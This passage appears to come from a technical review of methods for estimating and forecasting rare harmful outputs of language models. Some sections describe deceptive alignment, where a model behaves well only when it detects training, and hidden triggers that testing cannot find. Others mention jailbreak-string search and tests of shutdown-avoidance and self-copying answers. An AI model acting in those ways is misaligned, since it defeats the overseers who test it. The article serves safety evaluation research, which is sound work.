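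The paper reports that the method needs up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling, but this figure is for a classification task. The task used requests from HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, that drew no compliant answer in 100 attempts. Each method had to distinguish requests that drew at least one compliant answer in 100,000 attempts from those that drew none. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random request from the first group gets a higher estimate than a random request from the second. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The method can therefore help find the riskier prompts in a large set, but the result doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

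Logit Path Extrapolation also outperformed importance sampling on this task. However, the importance sampling in that comparison drew directly from the unsafe variant, without the tuned steering strength, mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to control the importance weights, so we don't know which method would perform better if both were properly tuned.

A more basic objection is that the unsafe variant may fail in different ways from the target model. For example, the target model might give one kind of harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and another kind once in a million, while the variant gives only the second kind often. The second kind would then account for nearly all the failures in the blends where failures are common enough to measure. The line would give an estimate of about one in a million, when the true total is 11 in a million. Importance sampling also has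 trouble in this situation, as answer B showed, but its error shrinks with enough samples. More samples from the same blends would make the line more precise without removing this error.

### Markov chains

Dorman and colleagues use a method from physics that explores rare outputs by making a long series of edits. They start with a score s(x) that measures the property of interest, and define a tilted version of the model's distribution:

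p_b(x) = p(x) · exp(b · s(x)) / Z(b)

A larger b shifts probability toward responses with higher scores, and Z(b) makes the probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution has the same form as the optimum of safety training under a KL penalty, with the score in place of the reward.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly because Z(b) is unknown, so Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain, a process in which each step depends only on the one before. At each step, the program cuts the current response at a random point and has the model write a new ending. For responses of equal length, the program accepts the new version with probability

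min(1, exp(b · (new score − old score)))

and otherwise keeps the old one. A higher score always gets through, and a lower one sometimes does. In a conference talk on the work, Dorman and colleagues gave an example with a readability index, which is higher for more difficult text. Replacing "dazzling" with "cloudy" in a sentence about the sky lowered the index from 2.26 to 0.91, and the acceptance probability was 0.87, which corresponds to a b of 0.1. After enough steps, the responses follow the tilted distribution.

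They run chains at several values of b and combine them with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR). MBAR estimates all the unknown Z values together, then reweights the samples to recover the original distribution. The model's own probabilities cancel out of these weights, so the method needs only the responses and their scores. In principle, outside researchers could use it on a commercial model without access to the model's parameters.

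In the test on a children's story model with 8 million parameters, Dorman and colleagues generated about 8 million continuations of one prompt, most of them by rewriting only part of an earlier one. They compared the results with about 4 million direct samples, which took a similar number of tokens. The rewriting method produced some stories that were much harder to read than any in the direct sample. Many of these were nonsense, such as a rhinoceros's name followed by "ru" dozens of times, to which the model gave a surprisingly high probability. A developer could filter out such text with little computation by checking for repeated tokens.

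In the talk, Dorman and colleagues reported estimating probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, which they described as a 100-million-fold improvement over direct sampling. Direct sampling would indeed need about 10¹⁴ samples to produce such an event once, but the paper counts 8 million completions, which makes the ratio closer to 10 million. Neither ratio measures accuracy, because no direct sample is large enough to check an estimate of 10⁻¹⁴. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by almost their full value. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

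The method may also do much worse on other kinds of event. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known probabilities, it never found any rarer than about one in 100,000. This is probably because a chain can reach unreadable text through many small increases in the score, but may have no such route to an isolated type of response. Dorman and colleagues say that researchers will need a smoother substitute score for properties that are nearly always absent, one that rises as a response gets closer to the target. Nobody has yet shown that such a score works with this method for harmful answers.

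### Changing the definition of harm

Developers sometimes change what they count as harmful after a test. With direct sampling, they can apply the new definition to the stored answers. They can do the same with the weighted ensemble, because all its text comes from the target model and the weights don't depend on the definition.

Reusing samples after the definition of failure changes is harder with a proposal model, because it is designed to produce one kind of failure. Liu and colleagues tested this on toxic stories by lowering the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 and reusing the samples collected for the stricter definition. The true rate rose from 4.39 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.89 × 10⁻⁴. The weighted ensemble estimated 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ with its best groupings, whereas twisted sequential Monte Carlo and the method of Angell and colleagues estimated only 1.13 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. Mixing some of the target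 model into the proposal gives the milder stories a nonzero chance of being sampled, so the estimate remains unbiased in theory, but too few of them appear in a sample of practical size. Narrowing the definition should cause less trouble, since the proposal model already produces the answers that still count.

### Choosing between the methods

The table shows the lowest rates at which researchers compared each method with an independent reference.

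| Method | Bias | Access needed | Main extra cost | Lowest rate checked | If the definition widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | None | Answers only | Very many answers | Limited by sample size | Relabel stored answers |
| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | None if support is shared | Model weights | Steering and tuning | About 10⁻⁴ by its developers | Often too low |
| Trained proposal (Yang and colleagues) | None if support is shared | Model weights | Training a copy | 10⁻⁹, for simple events | Probably too low |
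| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | None in theory | Token probabilities | Training a predictor | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | Often too low |
| Weighted ensemble | None | Activations for good results | Grouping partial responses | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | Relabel stored answers |
| Logit Path Extrapolation | Yes, if the line is not straight | Logits of both models | A less safe variant | About 10⁻⁵, ranking only | Relabel and refit |
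| Markov chain | Shrinks as the chain gets longer | Answers and a score | Millions of answers | About 10⁻⁵ by Yang and colleagues | Uncertain where chains rarely went |

A developer who gets one estimate per prompt may be better off with a slightly biased method that is rarely wrong by more than a factor of two than with an unbiased one that is usually too low and occasionally 20 times too high. For risks of 1% or more, about a thousand direct samples give a usable estimate, and more complicated methods add little. For risks between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, a well-tuned proposal model or weighted ensemble can considerably reduce the number of samples needed, although the size of the reduction seems to vary a lot between set-ups.

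There is little evidence on how accurate the estimates are for rarer harms. Estimates for harmful answers from chat models have been checked only down to about one in 100,000, and the successful tests at one in a billion used simple events. We would trust an estimate of one in a million more if two methods that fail in different ways, such as a weighted ensemble and a trained proposal model, agreed on it.

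Outside researchers have fewer options. Without a model's activations, they would have to guide the weighted ensemble by the harm score alone, which did worse than direct sampling on the toxic stories. Both the ensemble and the Markov chain also require a service that lets researchers continue a partial response. Dorman and colleagues estimate that the chain uses about a billion tokens for a single prompt. That is modest for a large developer, since Google processes about a million times as many in a month, but a developer may want estimates for thousands of prompts.

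## How can it be estimated across a whole distribution of prompts?

Estimating the risk of each prompt separately takes a lot of compute when a developer cares about everything users might type. The developer can instead treat the prompt as random and estimate the chance that a prompt drawn from some distribution makes the model fail. Wu and Hilton call this task low probability estimation when the chance is too small to measure by direct sampling.

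In the version they studied, the model uses argmax decoding and the failure is one particular token. Let u_i(x) be the logit of token i after prompt x, and let t be the target token. The task is to estimate

P( u_t(x) > u_i(x) for every other token i )

where x is a prompt drawn from a specified distribution. With argmax decoding, each prompt's query risk is either 1 or 0, so this probability is the share of prompts that fail. It therefore measures the prompt tail, whereas the single-prompt methods measure the output tail.

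Wu and Hilton used three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with one, two and four layers. They drew each token of a prompt independently so that they could write down the distributions exactly. The eight distributions included random hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code, Spanish words, and capital letters following "He screamed:". The prompts were 21 to 34 tokens long and mostly gibberish. For each model and distribution, they picked up to 256 target tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and gave each method about 65,536 runs of the model. With that many runs, direct sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

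### Searching for prompts that fail

Two of their four methods use importance sampling, drawing prompts from a distribution q that favours the target token instead of from the original distribution p.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) changes the odds of each token at each position separately:

q_i(token) ∝ p_i(token) · exp( s_i(token)/T )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The score s_i(token) estimates how much placing that token at position i would raise the target's logit, and T sets how strongly the method favours high scores. ITGIS computes the scores from gradients, averaged over prompts drawn from q. Since q and the scores depend on each other, the method alternates between updating them.

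ITGIS misses combinations of tokens. A model might produce the target only when the last two tokens of the prompt match, in which case neither token helps on its own. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) therefore scores the whole prompt by the target's logit:

q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( u_t(x)/T )

It samples from this distribution with a Markov chain that replaces one prompt token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted the method for choosing candidate replacements from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

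### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods run the model on ordinary random prompts and never need to find one that fails.

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD) is a simple baseline. For each prompt, it records the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then fits a normal distribution to the gaps. If the average gap is −12 and the standard deviation is 2.5, the target wins only when the gap is at least 4.8 standard deviations above average. Under a normal distribution, this happens about once in 1.3 million prompts. (Wu and Hilton used a slightly adjusted curve.)

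Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) takes the activation vector just before the model computes its logits and splits it into a component a, which lies along a direction that favours the target token, and a remainder b. It then adds the a from each prompt to the b from every other prompt and counts how many combinations would produce the target. With 65,536 prompts, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event.

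The method assumes that a and b are independent, and it works best when both contribute about equally to the target token. In an idealised case with an equal split, detecting an event with probability p takes about 1/√p prompts, so a one-in-100-million event takes about 10,000 prompts instead of 100 million. If only a affects the target token, recombining gives no benefit.

### Search came out ahead

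Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss:

loss = r − ln r − 1, with r = true probability / estimate

A perfect estimate has a loss of zero. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, so underestimates are penalized more. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first row, which stands in for direct sampling, uses the best single constant as the estimate for every token.

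| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both search methods beat both extrapolation methods. MHIS overtook ITGIS as the models got larger, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Even the best score on the four-layer model is equivalent to every estimate being about 3.8 times too low or about 11 times too high. The results also varied a lot between distributions, with the loss of MHIS on the four-layer model ranging from 0.55 to 2.30.

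More prompts improved QLD only up to a point, and it stayed worse than the search methods. Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption.

The table's results depend on an adjustment that a developer could not make in practice. The Itakura–Saito loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton transformed each estimate x into a·xᶜ + b, choosing a, b and c to minimise the loss. This turns every zero into the small positive number b, but choosing b well requires knowing the true probabilities of other, similarly rare tokens.

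### Splitting one small probability into larger ones

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) uses the same benchmark with a new method and a new way of scoring. The method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), gives each activation a score equal to the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. The target becomes the top token when this score reaches zero. GA-AMLS raises a threshold toward zero in stages and estimates the chance that an activation passes each stage given that it passed the one before.

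Suppose we start with 2,000 activations from random prompts and set each threshold so that 2% of them pass, until zero is within reach.

| Level | Threshold | Share that pass | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 2% | 0.02 |
| 2 | −5 | 2% | 0.0004 |
| 3 | −3 | 2% | 0.000008 |
| 4 | −1 | 2% | 0.00000016 |
| 5 | 0 | 5% | 0.000000008 |

The estimate is 8 in a billion, although each stage had a probability of at least 2%. Direct sampling would need about 125 million prompts to produce one such event.

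After each level, the method discards the activations that failed and copies the remaining 40 until there are 2,000 again. It then moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that would take the copy back below the threshold. Without these steps, the population would soon consist of copies of a few activations. The steps follow a probability distribution fitted to activations from 65,536 random prompts, so the copies stay close to activations that real prompts might produce. Parulekar and Liu's version keeps about 40% of the activations at each level, so a one-in-100,000 event takes about 13 levels and a one-in-a-billion event about 23.

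Weighted ensemble sampling also copies promising candidates, but its candidates are partial responses to one prompt. Activations are easier to change in small steps than text because they are continuous, while text can only change by whole tokens.

### Zeros, overestimates and the cost of each

The search methods return zero when none of the prompts they try produces the target, which happened often for the rarest tokens. QLD seldom returns zero but tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Its preparation step makes a and b uncorrelated, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if a large a only ever occurs with a small b, QLD would still pair the large a with large values of b and count combinations that no prompt produces. Dependence could also cause underestimates, but Parulekar and Liu mostly saw overestimates.

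They wanted a loss that is finite for an estimate of zero and lets the user decide how much worse it is to underestimate. Their shifted-power Bregman (SPB) loss is

loss = p^(α−2) · ∫ (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = p̂

where p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite at zero. If ε is zero, setting α to 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and setting it to 1.5 makes errors in both directions cost the same. We calculated the following examples with the values of ε that Parulekar and Liu used.

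| Estimate of a one-in-100-million event | Loss, α = 1.5 | Loss, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| Zero | about 100 | about 30,000 |

The next table shows their results, averaged over the eight distributions.

| Layers | α | ITGIS | MHIS | QLD | GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
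| 4 | 1.5 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |
| 1 | 2 | 83,800 | 312,000 | 8 | 670 |
| 2 | 2 | 338,000 | 285,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 2 | 538,000 | 279,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The search methods, which performed best in 2024, now rank last. This seems to be mainly because nobody replaced their estimates of zero with better guesses. Their exact scores mean little, because the penalty for a zero depends mostly on ε. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code, which improved its results. Wu and Hilton had mentioned minor bugs in the same procedure but did not expect them to matter.

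The ranking of the other two methods depends on α. GA-AMLS does better when overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, though only barely on the two-layer model. QLD does much better when underestimates are penalized more, because most of its errors are overestimates. Parulekar and Liu conclude that a developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer QLD, and one who wants to avoid false alarms might prefer GA-AMLS.

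We would be cautious about relying on QLD's errors to be overestimates. With α set to 2, even an estimate of 100% for a one-in-a-billion event would give a loss of only about 20. QLD's average loss of about 14,600 on hexadecimal prompts with the two-layer model must therefore come from severe underestimates.

GA-AMLS's estimates depend on the distribution fitted to the activations. In a small test on 12 hexadecimal targets, replacing the default distribution with a normal one raised the share of estimates that were at least 1,000 times too low from 8% to 92%. The method can also reach activations that no actual prompt would produce. On the two-layer model, it took 408 seconds per target token, compared with 1.33 for QLD and 72 to 132 for the search methods.

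The true probabilities are uncertain too. A one-in-a-billion token should appear only about four times in the 4.3 billion reference prompts, so its measured frequency has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD on every model at an α of 1.5.

### Failures that no search can find

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did their work, favours extrapolation even though search performed better in ARC's own comparison. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024) says that more advanced search methods, such as twisted sequential Monte Carlo, might have done better still. ARC did not try them because it was more interested in methods that work when search is hopeless.

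Its example is SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but we can easily estimate that a random input has about a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance of giving it. Similarly, a model might misbehave only when the SHA-256 value of the prompt begins with 100 zeros. No practical search would find a failing prompt, but someone who understood the rule could calculate the probability of failure at once.

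That probability would be about 8 in 10³¹, so it would matter only if the trigger were much more common in deployment than in testing. ARC is particularly concerned about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only when it detects signs that it is in training. ARC suggests testing for this with a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any prompt the model might receive in deployment. The definition of catastrophe would have to be very strict, or the model's outputs would sometimes meet it by accident.

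We doubt that QLD or GA-AMLS would detect such a trigger. Both start from activations on random prompts, and a rule that never fires on those prompts may leave no sign in the activations. ARC has since moved to what it calls mechanistic estimation, which tries to deduce a model's behaviour from its structure. ARC has no formal definition of the term, but *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) explains the principle that one should never assume unchecked behaviour resembles the behaviour one has checked.

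ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it roughly by direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but measuring each condition separately and multiplying the estimates takes only about three million.

The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. ARC argues that such a coincidence must have a cause in the model's structure, and that a good estimator could use an explanation of that cause. It conjectures that, for any type of network, a mechanistic estimator with a suitable explanation can be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computation, and calls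 this the matching sampling principle.

### Estimates without running the network

So far, ARC has its clearest results on networks that have learned nothing. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple type of network, with random weights and normally distributed inputs. (This is Wilson Wu, whereas Hilton's co-author was Gabriel Wu.)

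Their method, cumulant propagation, never runs the network on an input. It starts with a description of the input distribution and calculates how each layer changes it. The description consists of cumulants, which are summary statistics: first the means, then the variances and covariances, then higher-order terms that measure how far the distribution departs from a normal one. In a wide random network, these departures are small, so a few orders of cumulants are enough. For a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues prove that one version reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width, provided the required error is small enough. (The proof covers polynomial activation functions.)

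Cumulant propagation had the largest advantage for rare events. It was used to estimate the chance that a value in the last hidden layer exceeds 3, with about as much computation as 5,695 direct samples. With that many samples, direct sampling is worse than guessing zero for any probability below about 1 in 5,700. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it beat every alternative tested until the probabilities were almost 10,000 times lower.

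The method's advantage over sampling shrinks as networks get deeper. In a test of estimating average outputs for networks with eight hidden layers and a width of 256, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* also reports that the current code often takes longer to run than sampling, even when it does fewer calculations.

Training is a more serious obstacle, since it can make particular higher-order terms important, and the method would have to track those terms. ARC hopes to identify them by observing the network as it trains. The ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. Real prompts are another difficulty, because no formula describes what people type into a chatbot. ARC would accept learning about users from samples, since users haven't been trained to look safe.

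### Small models and single tokens

The trained models in both benchmark studies had at most four layers, and every failure was a single token. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that a developer worried about one token could block it with a filter. Harmful answers take many tokens, and the prompts that produce them are coherent requests rather than strings of independent tokens. Parulekar and Liu say that nobody has tested whether their results hold for modern models.

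A single token can represent a more complicated failure if it comes from a judge model. Wu and Hilton give the example of asking GPT-4 whether a model's code contains bugs and checking whether the reply ends in "YES". The same approach could turn "the model gives usable weapon instructions" into a one-token event. But neither study tried using a judge, and an estimator would have to account for the model, hundreds of tokens of output and the judge together. The judge's mistakes would also affect its estimates. ITGIS and MHIS would need gradients through that whole chain, and QLD would have to extrapolate from the judge's activations.

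## Can a small test forecast failures at deployment scale?

A pre-release test might contain 1,000 prompts, while a popular assistant answers billions of messages a day. The test will almost certainly miss the riskiest prompt in that traffic, and a test without failures rules out very little. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each test prompt's query risk, the probability that it produces a failure. Prompts with query risks of one in 10,000 and one in a trillion will both nearly always pass a single trial, but the first is far more worrying. They forecast how high the risk will get in a much larger set of prompts from how steeply it rises among the riskiest test prompts.

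### Fitting a line to the ten riskiest prompts

The method has six steps:

1. Measure the query risk p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. For each of the ten highest scores, estimate the survival probability S, the chance that a random prompt scores at least as high. In a test of 1,000 prompts, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
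4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through these ten points. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
5. Among n prompts, we should expect the riskiest to be roughly a one-in-n prompt. Setting S to 1/n and solving for the score gives Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.
6. Convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

Jones and colleagues print a minus sign before b in step 5, but a plus sign follows from their line. The double logarithm in step 2 maps the range from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so extending their line can never produce a probability above 1.

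Suppose that the riskiest of 1,000 test prompts has a query risk of one in 10,000, the tenth riskiest has a risk of one in a million, and the eight between them lie on the same line. The two scores are −2.22 and −2.63, which gives a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. For a deployment of 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so

Q(100,000) = −(11.51 − 19.52)/(−5.68) = −1.41

and the forecast risk is exp(−exp(1.41)), or about 1.7%.

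| Number of prompts | Score Q(n) | Forecast risk of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.00 | 6.5% |

Written as powers of ten, the risks in the table are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻²·⁶⁷, 10⁻¹·⁷⁸ and 10⁻¹·¹⁹. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts moves the exponent a third of the way to zero. This is the power law that Jones and colleagues report between −log p and n.

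The justification for a straight line comes from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate things like the height of a once-in-a-century flood. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows a distribution with one of three shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which log S is close to a straight line at high scores. They offer an intuition for this choice based on how language models' losses fall with more training, but the main support is that the line fitted their data fairly well.

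### Three forecasts from one line

Jones and colleagues use the line to forecast three quantities.

- Worst-query risk is the highest query risk among n prompts. In the example it is 1.7% for 100,000 prompts.
- Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts whose query risk exceeds a threshold. To forecast it, we convert the threshold to a score and read S off the line. In the example, about one prompt in 51,000 has a risk above 1%.
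- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each of n prompts once, or 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Jones and colleagues forecast it by simulation, drawing ordinary prompts' risks from the test results and the highest risks from the line.

In the example, aggregate risk over 100,000 prompts is roughly 10%, about six times the worst-query risk. A developer worried about a jailbreak that anyone can reuse would look at the first two quantities, and one worried about a single catastrophic answer would look at the third.

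### Tests against known answers

Checking a forecast requires measuring the full deployment, so Jones and colleagues kept their deployments small. They chose 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each one, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 prompts designed to elicit instructions. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both.

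The baseline was a log-normal forecast, which fits a normal distribution to all the test scores instead of fitting a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
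| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line also made the more dangerous error, underestimating the worst-query risk, less often than the baseline did (34% of cases compared with 72%). Its average error for that risk fell from about 2.0 with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, while the baseline barely improved.

Much of the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50, comes from a minority of very bad forecasts. Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Jones and colleagues highlight a better result for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, where 86% were within a factor of ten.

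Most of these tests used a proxy for query risk. For worst-query risk and aggregate risk, p was the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a statement of which household products produce chlorine gas. This probability is quick to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same information. Many of the probabilities were far too small to matter (the plots extend down to 10⁻⁴⁰), and forecasts in that range can be wrong by several orders of magnitude without affecting any decision. For behaviour frequency, p was the probability of a key word given the start of the sentence, which corresponds to an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer.

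A smaller experiment measured something closer to real query risk. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 answers, and sometimes 500, to each of 10,000 prompts per substance from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and counted an answer as harmful if it contained the key word anywhere. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that deployment would be no worse than the riskiest test prompt. When the worst-query risk rose from below 50% in the test to above 50% in deployment, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time. However, these risks were high enough to measure with a few hundred answers, and the extrapolations covered a factor of 100 at most. The experiment is good evidence that the line forecasts well for prompts that fail fairly often, but it doesn't test risks near one in a million.

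The method also worked on prompts not designed to cause harm. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. They then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and forecast the highest probability that any of the system prompts would give the misaligned option. The method's average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no test prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely answer, the errors were 14 points for the method and 18 for the baseline. Answers to multiple-choice questions may also be poor predictors of what a model does when it acts freely.

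### Why the forecasts usually run high

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains where the errors come from by dividing the gap between the forecast score and the actual highest score into three main parts and a remainder.

The rank term exists even if the true tail is perfectly straight. It depends only on how many points the line uses and how much larger the deployment is than the test. With ten points, the forecast is too high on average by these amounts:

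| Deployment size ÷ test size | Average overprediction |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 2.26 |

One unit is how much the score grows when the number of prompts grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), which is 0.18 in the worked example. An overprediction of 1.53 units is therefore 0.27 on the score scale, which would mean forecasting a worst-query risk of 1.7% when the true risk is 0.5%. Simulations with a million trials per ratio matched the theory closely.

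The bias arises partly because the method fits log S as a function of the score, then uses the line in reverse to find the score for a given S. Chance scatter in the ten scores flattens the fitted line, so S falls to 1/n at a higher score. The figures in the table imply that the forecast score climbs about 32% too fast on average. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' findings that their forecasts were too high more often than too low and that the overestimates grew with the length of the extrapolation.

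The curvature term arises when the tail bends. The forecast is too high if very high scores become rare faster than a straight line predicts, and too low if they become rare more slowly. Extreme value theory protects against this error less than it might seem to, because the maximum of a large sample from a normal distribution approaches the Gumbel shape even though log S for that distribution keeps bending downward and never becomes straight.

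The occupancy term is the dangerous one. Suppose that one prompt in 20,000 belongs to a high-risk group, such as prompts in an unusual format that gets past the model's safety training. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 95% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 has a 99% chance of containing at least one. So about 94% of the time, the deployment includes high-risk prompts but the line is based only on ordinary ones, and the forecast will be too low if the riskiest prompt in the group is much worse than the riskiest ordinary one. The developer couldn't detect this from the ten test scores. Adding a safety margin learned from past forecasts wouldn't reliably fix it either, because the size of the gap is unrelated to those scores.

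Schwarzer and Niekum also ran forecasts on WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They used five scores, including the length of the answer, a toxicity rating and the probability that a small model's reply would begin with an offensive word. When they extrapolated from 5,000 conversations to 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for four scores and too low for one. The forecasts for answer length and toxicity were probably too high because the highest scores approach a maximum, while the extrapolated line continues past it. None of the five scores is a query risk, so the result mainly shows that real tails vary greatly in shape, even within one set of conversations.

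Even if Q(n), the one-in-n level, is estimated perfectly, the riskiest of n random prompts will exceed it about 63% of the time, so a developer who needs a safe bound should plan for a higher level.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecasts become more accurate. Their forecastability loss is

loss = Σⱼ wⱼ · (forecast score at rank j − actual score at rank j)²

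where rank 1 is the riskiest prompt in the deployment set, rank 2 the next riskiest, and so on. The weights wⱼ give each order of magnitude of deployment size equal importance. At every training step, the program splits a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a large deployment set, forecasts the second from the first, and adjusts the model to reduce the error.

A model's failures can become easier to forecast because they become more likely. In one illustration, a model was supposed to protect a secret password. Before training, the forecast probability that it would reveal the password on its riskiest prompt was 35%, and the true probability was 93%. After training on this loss alone, the forecast was 97.8% and the true probability was 98.3%. In their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore block any part of an update that would raise a prompt's risk, and penalise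 drift from the original behaviour.

The first experiment used the password task with a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. About 0.3% of the prompts were adversarial strings found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, so a test of 44 prompts usually had none, while a deployment of 891 usually had about three. On passwords held back from training, the typical forecast error fell from about 1.8 orders of magnitude to about 0.3. The highest probability of revealing the password fell by roughly 40 orders of magnitude. Ordinary training against leaks reduced this probability about as much, but changed the model's behaviour on unrelated prompts over 100 times more, as measured by KL divergence.

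When the leak probability is that low, forecast accuracy hardly matters. The adversarial strings also came from attacks on the original model, so the result doesn't show how well the retrained model would resist new attacks. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of only 1.4 over three runs, partly because the forecasts were better to begin with.

In the second experiment, a small network steered through an 8 × 8 grid toward a goal, and about 0.15% of the grids were full of traps. The risk score was regret, the shortfall from the best possible result. Forecastability training cut the squared forecast error 14-fold, and ordinary training cut it 15-fold. After a simple correction learned from known cases, the reductions were 52-fold with forecastability training and 26-fold with ordinary training. The worst regret fell to about 29% of its original value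 with forecastability training and 38% with ordinary training.

In both experiments, the training pool contained examples of the rare group. The loss can reduce the gap between ordinary and rare prompts only if training includes some of the rare ones, so it seems to offer little protection against a kind of failure the developers haven't thought of.

### Forecasting without a line

Angell and colleagues make a more modest prediction that needs no assumption about the shape of the tail. Let F(τ) be the share of test prompts with a query risk of at most τ. If new prompts come independently from the same distribution, then

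chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ

For instance, if 2% of test prompts have a risk above 10%, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too.

The formula was tested on 7,725 paraphrases of harmful requests, using 30% of them to predict the rest, and the predictions were close at several thresholds. The test was fairly easy because the paraphrases were split at random, so versions of the same request would normally appear in both parts. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the formula works for requests on new topics. The formula also can't predict failures above the highest value in the test. If no test prompt exceeds τ, then F(τ) is 1 and the predicted chance that any new prompt exceeds τ is zero, however many there are.

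Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer, and they suggest using these estimates in the extreme value forecast in place of the probabilities of fixed sentences. This would remove the weakest part of the original experiments, but errors in the estimates for the ten riskiest prompts would then affect the fitted line.

### When deployment differs from the test

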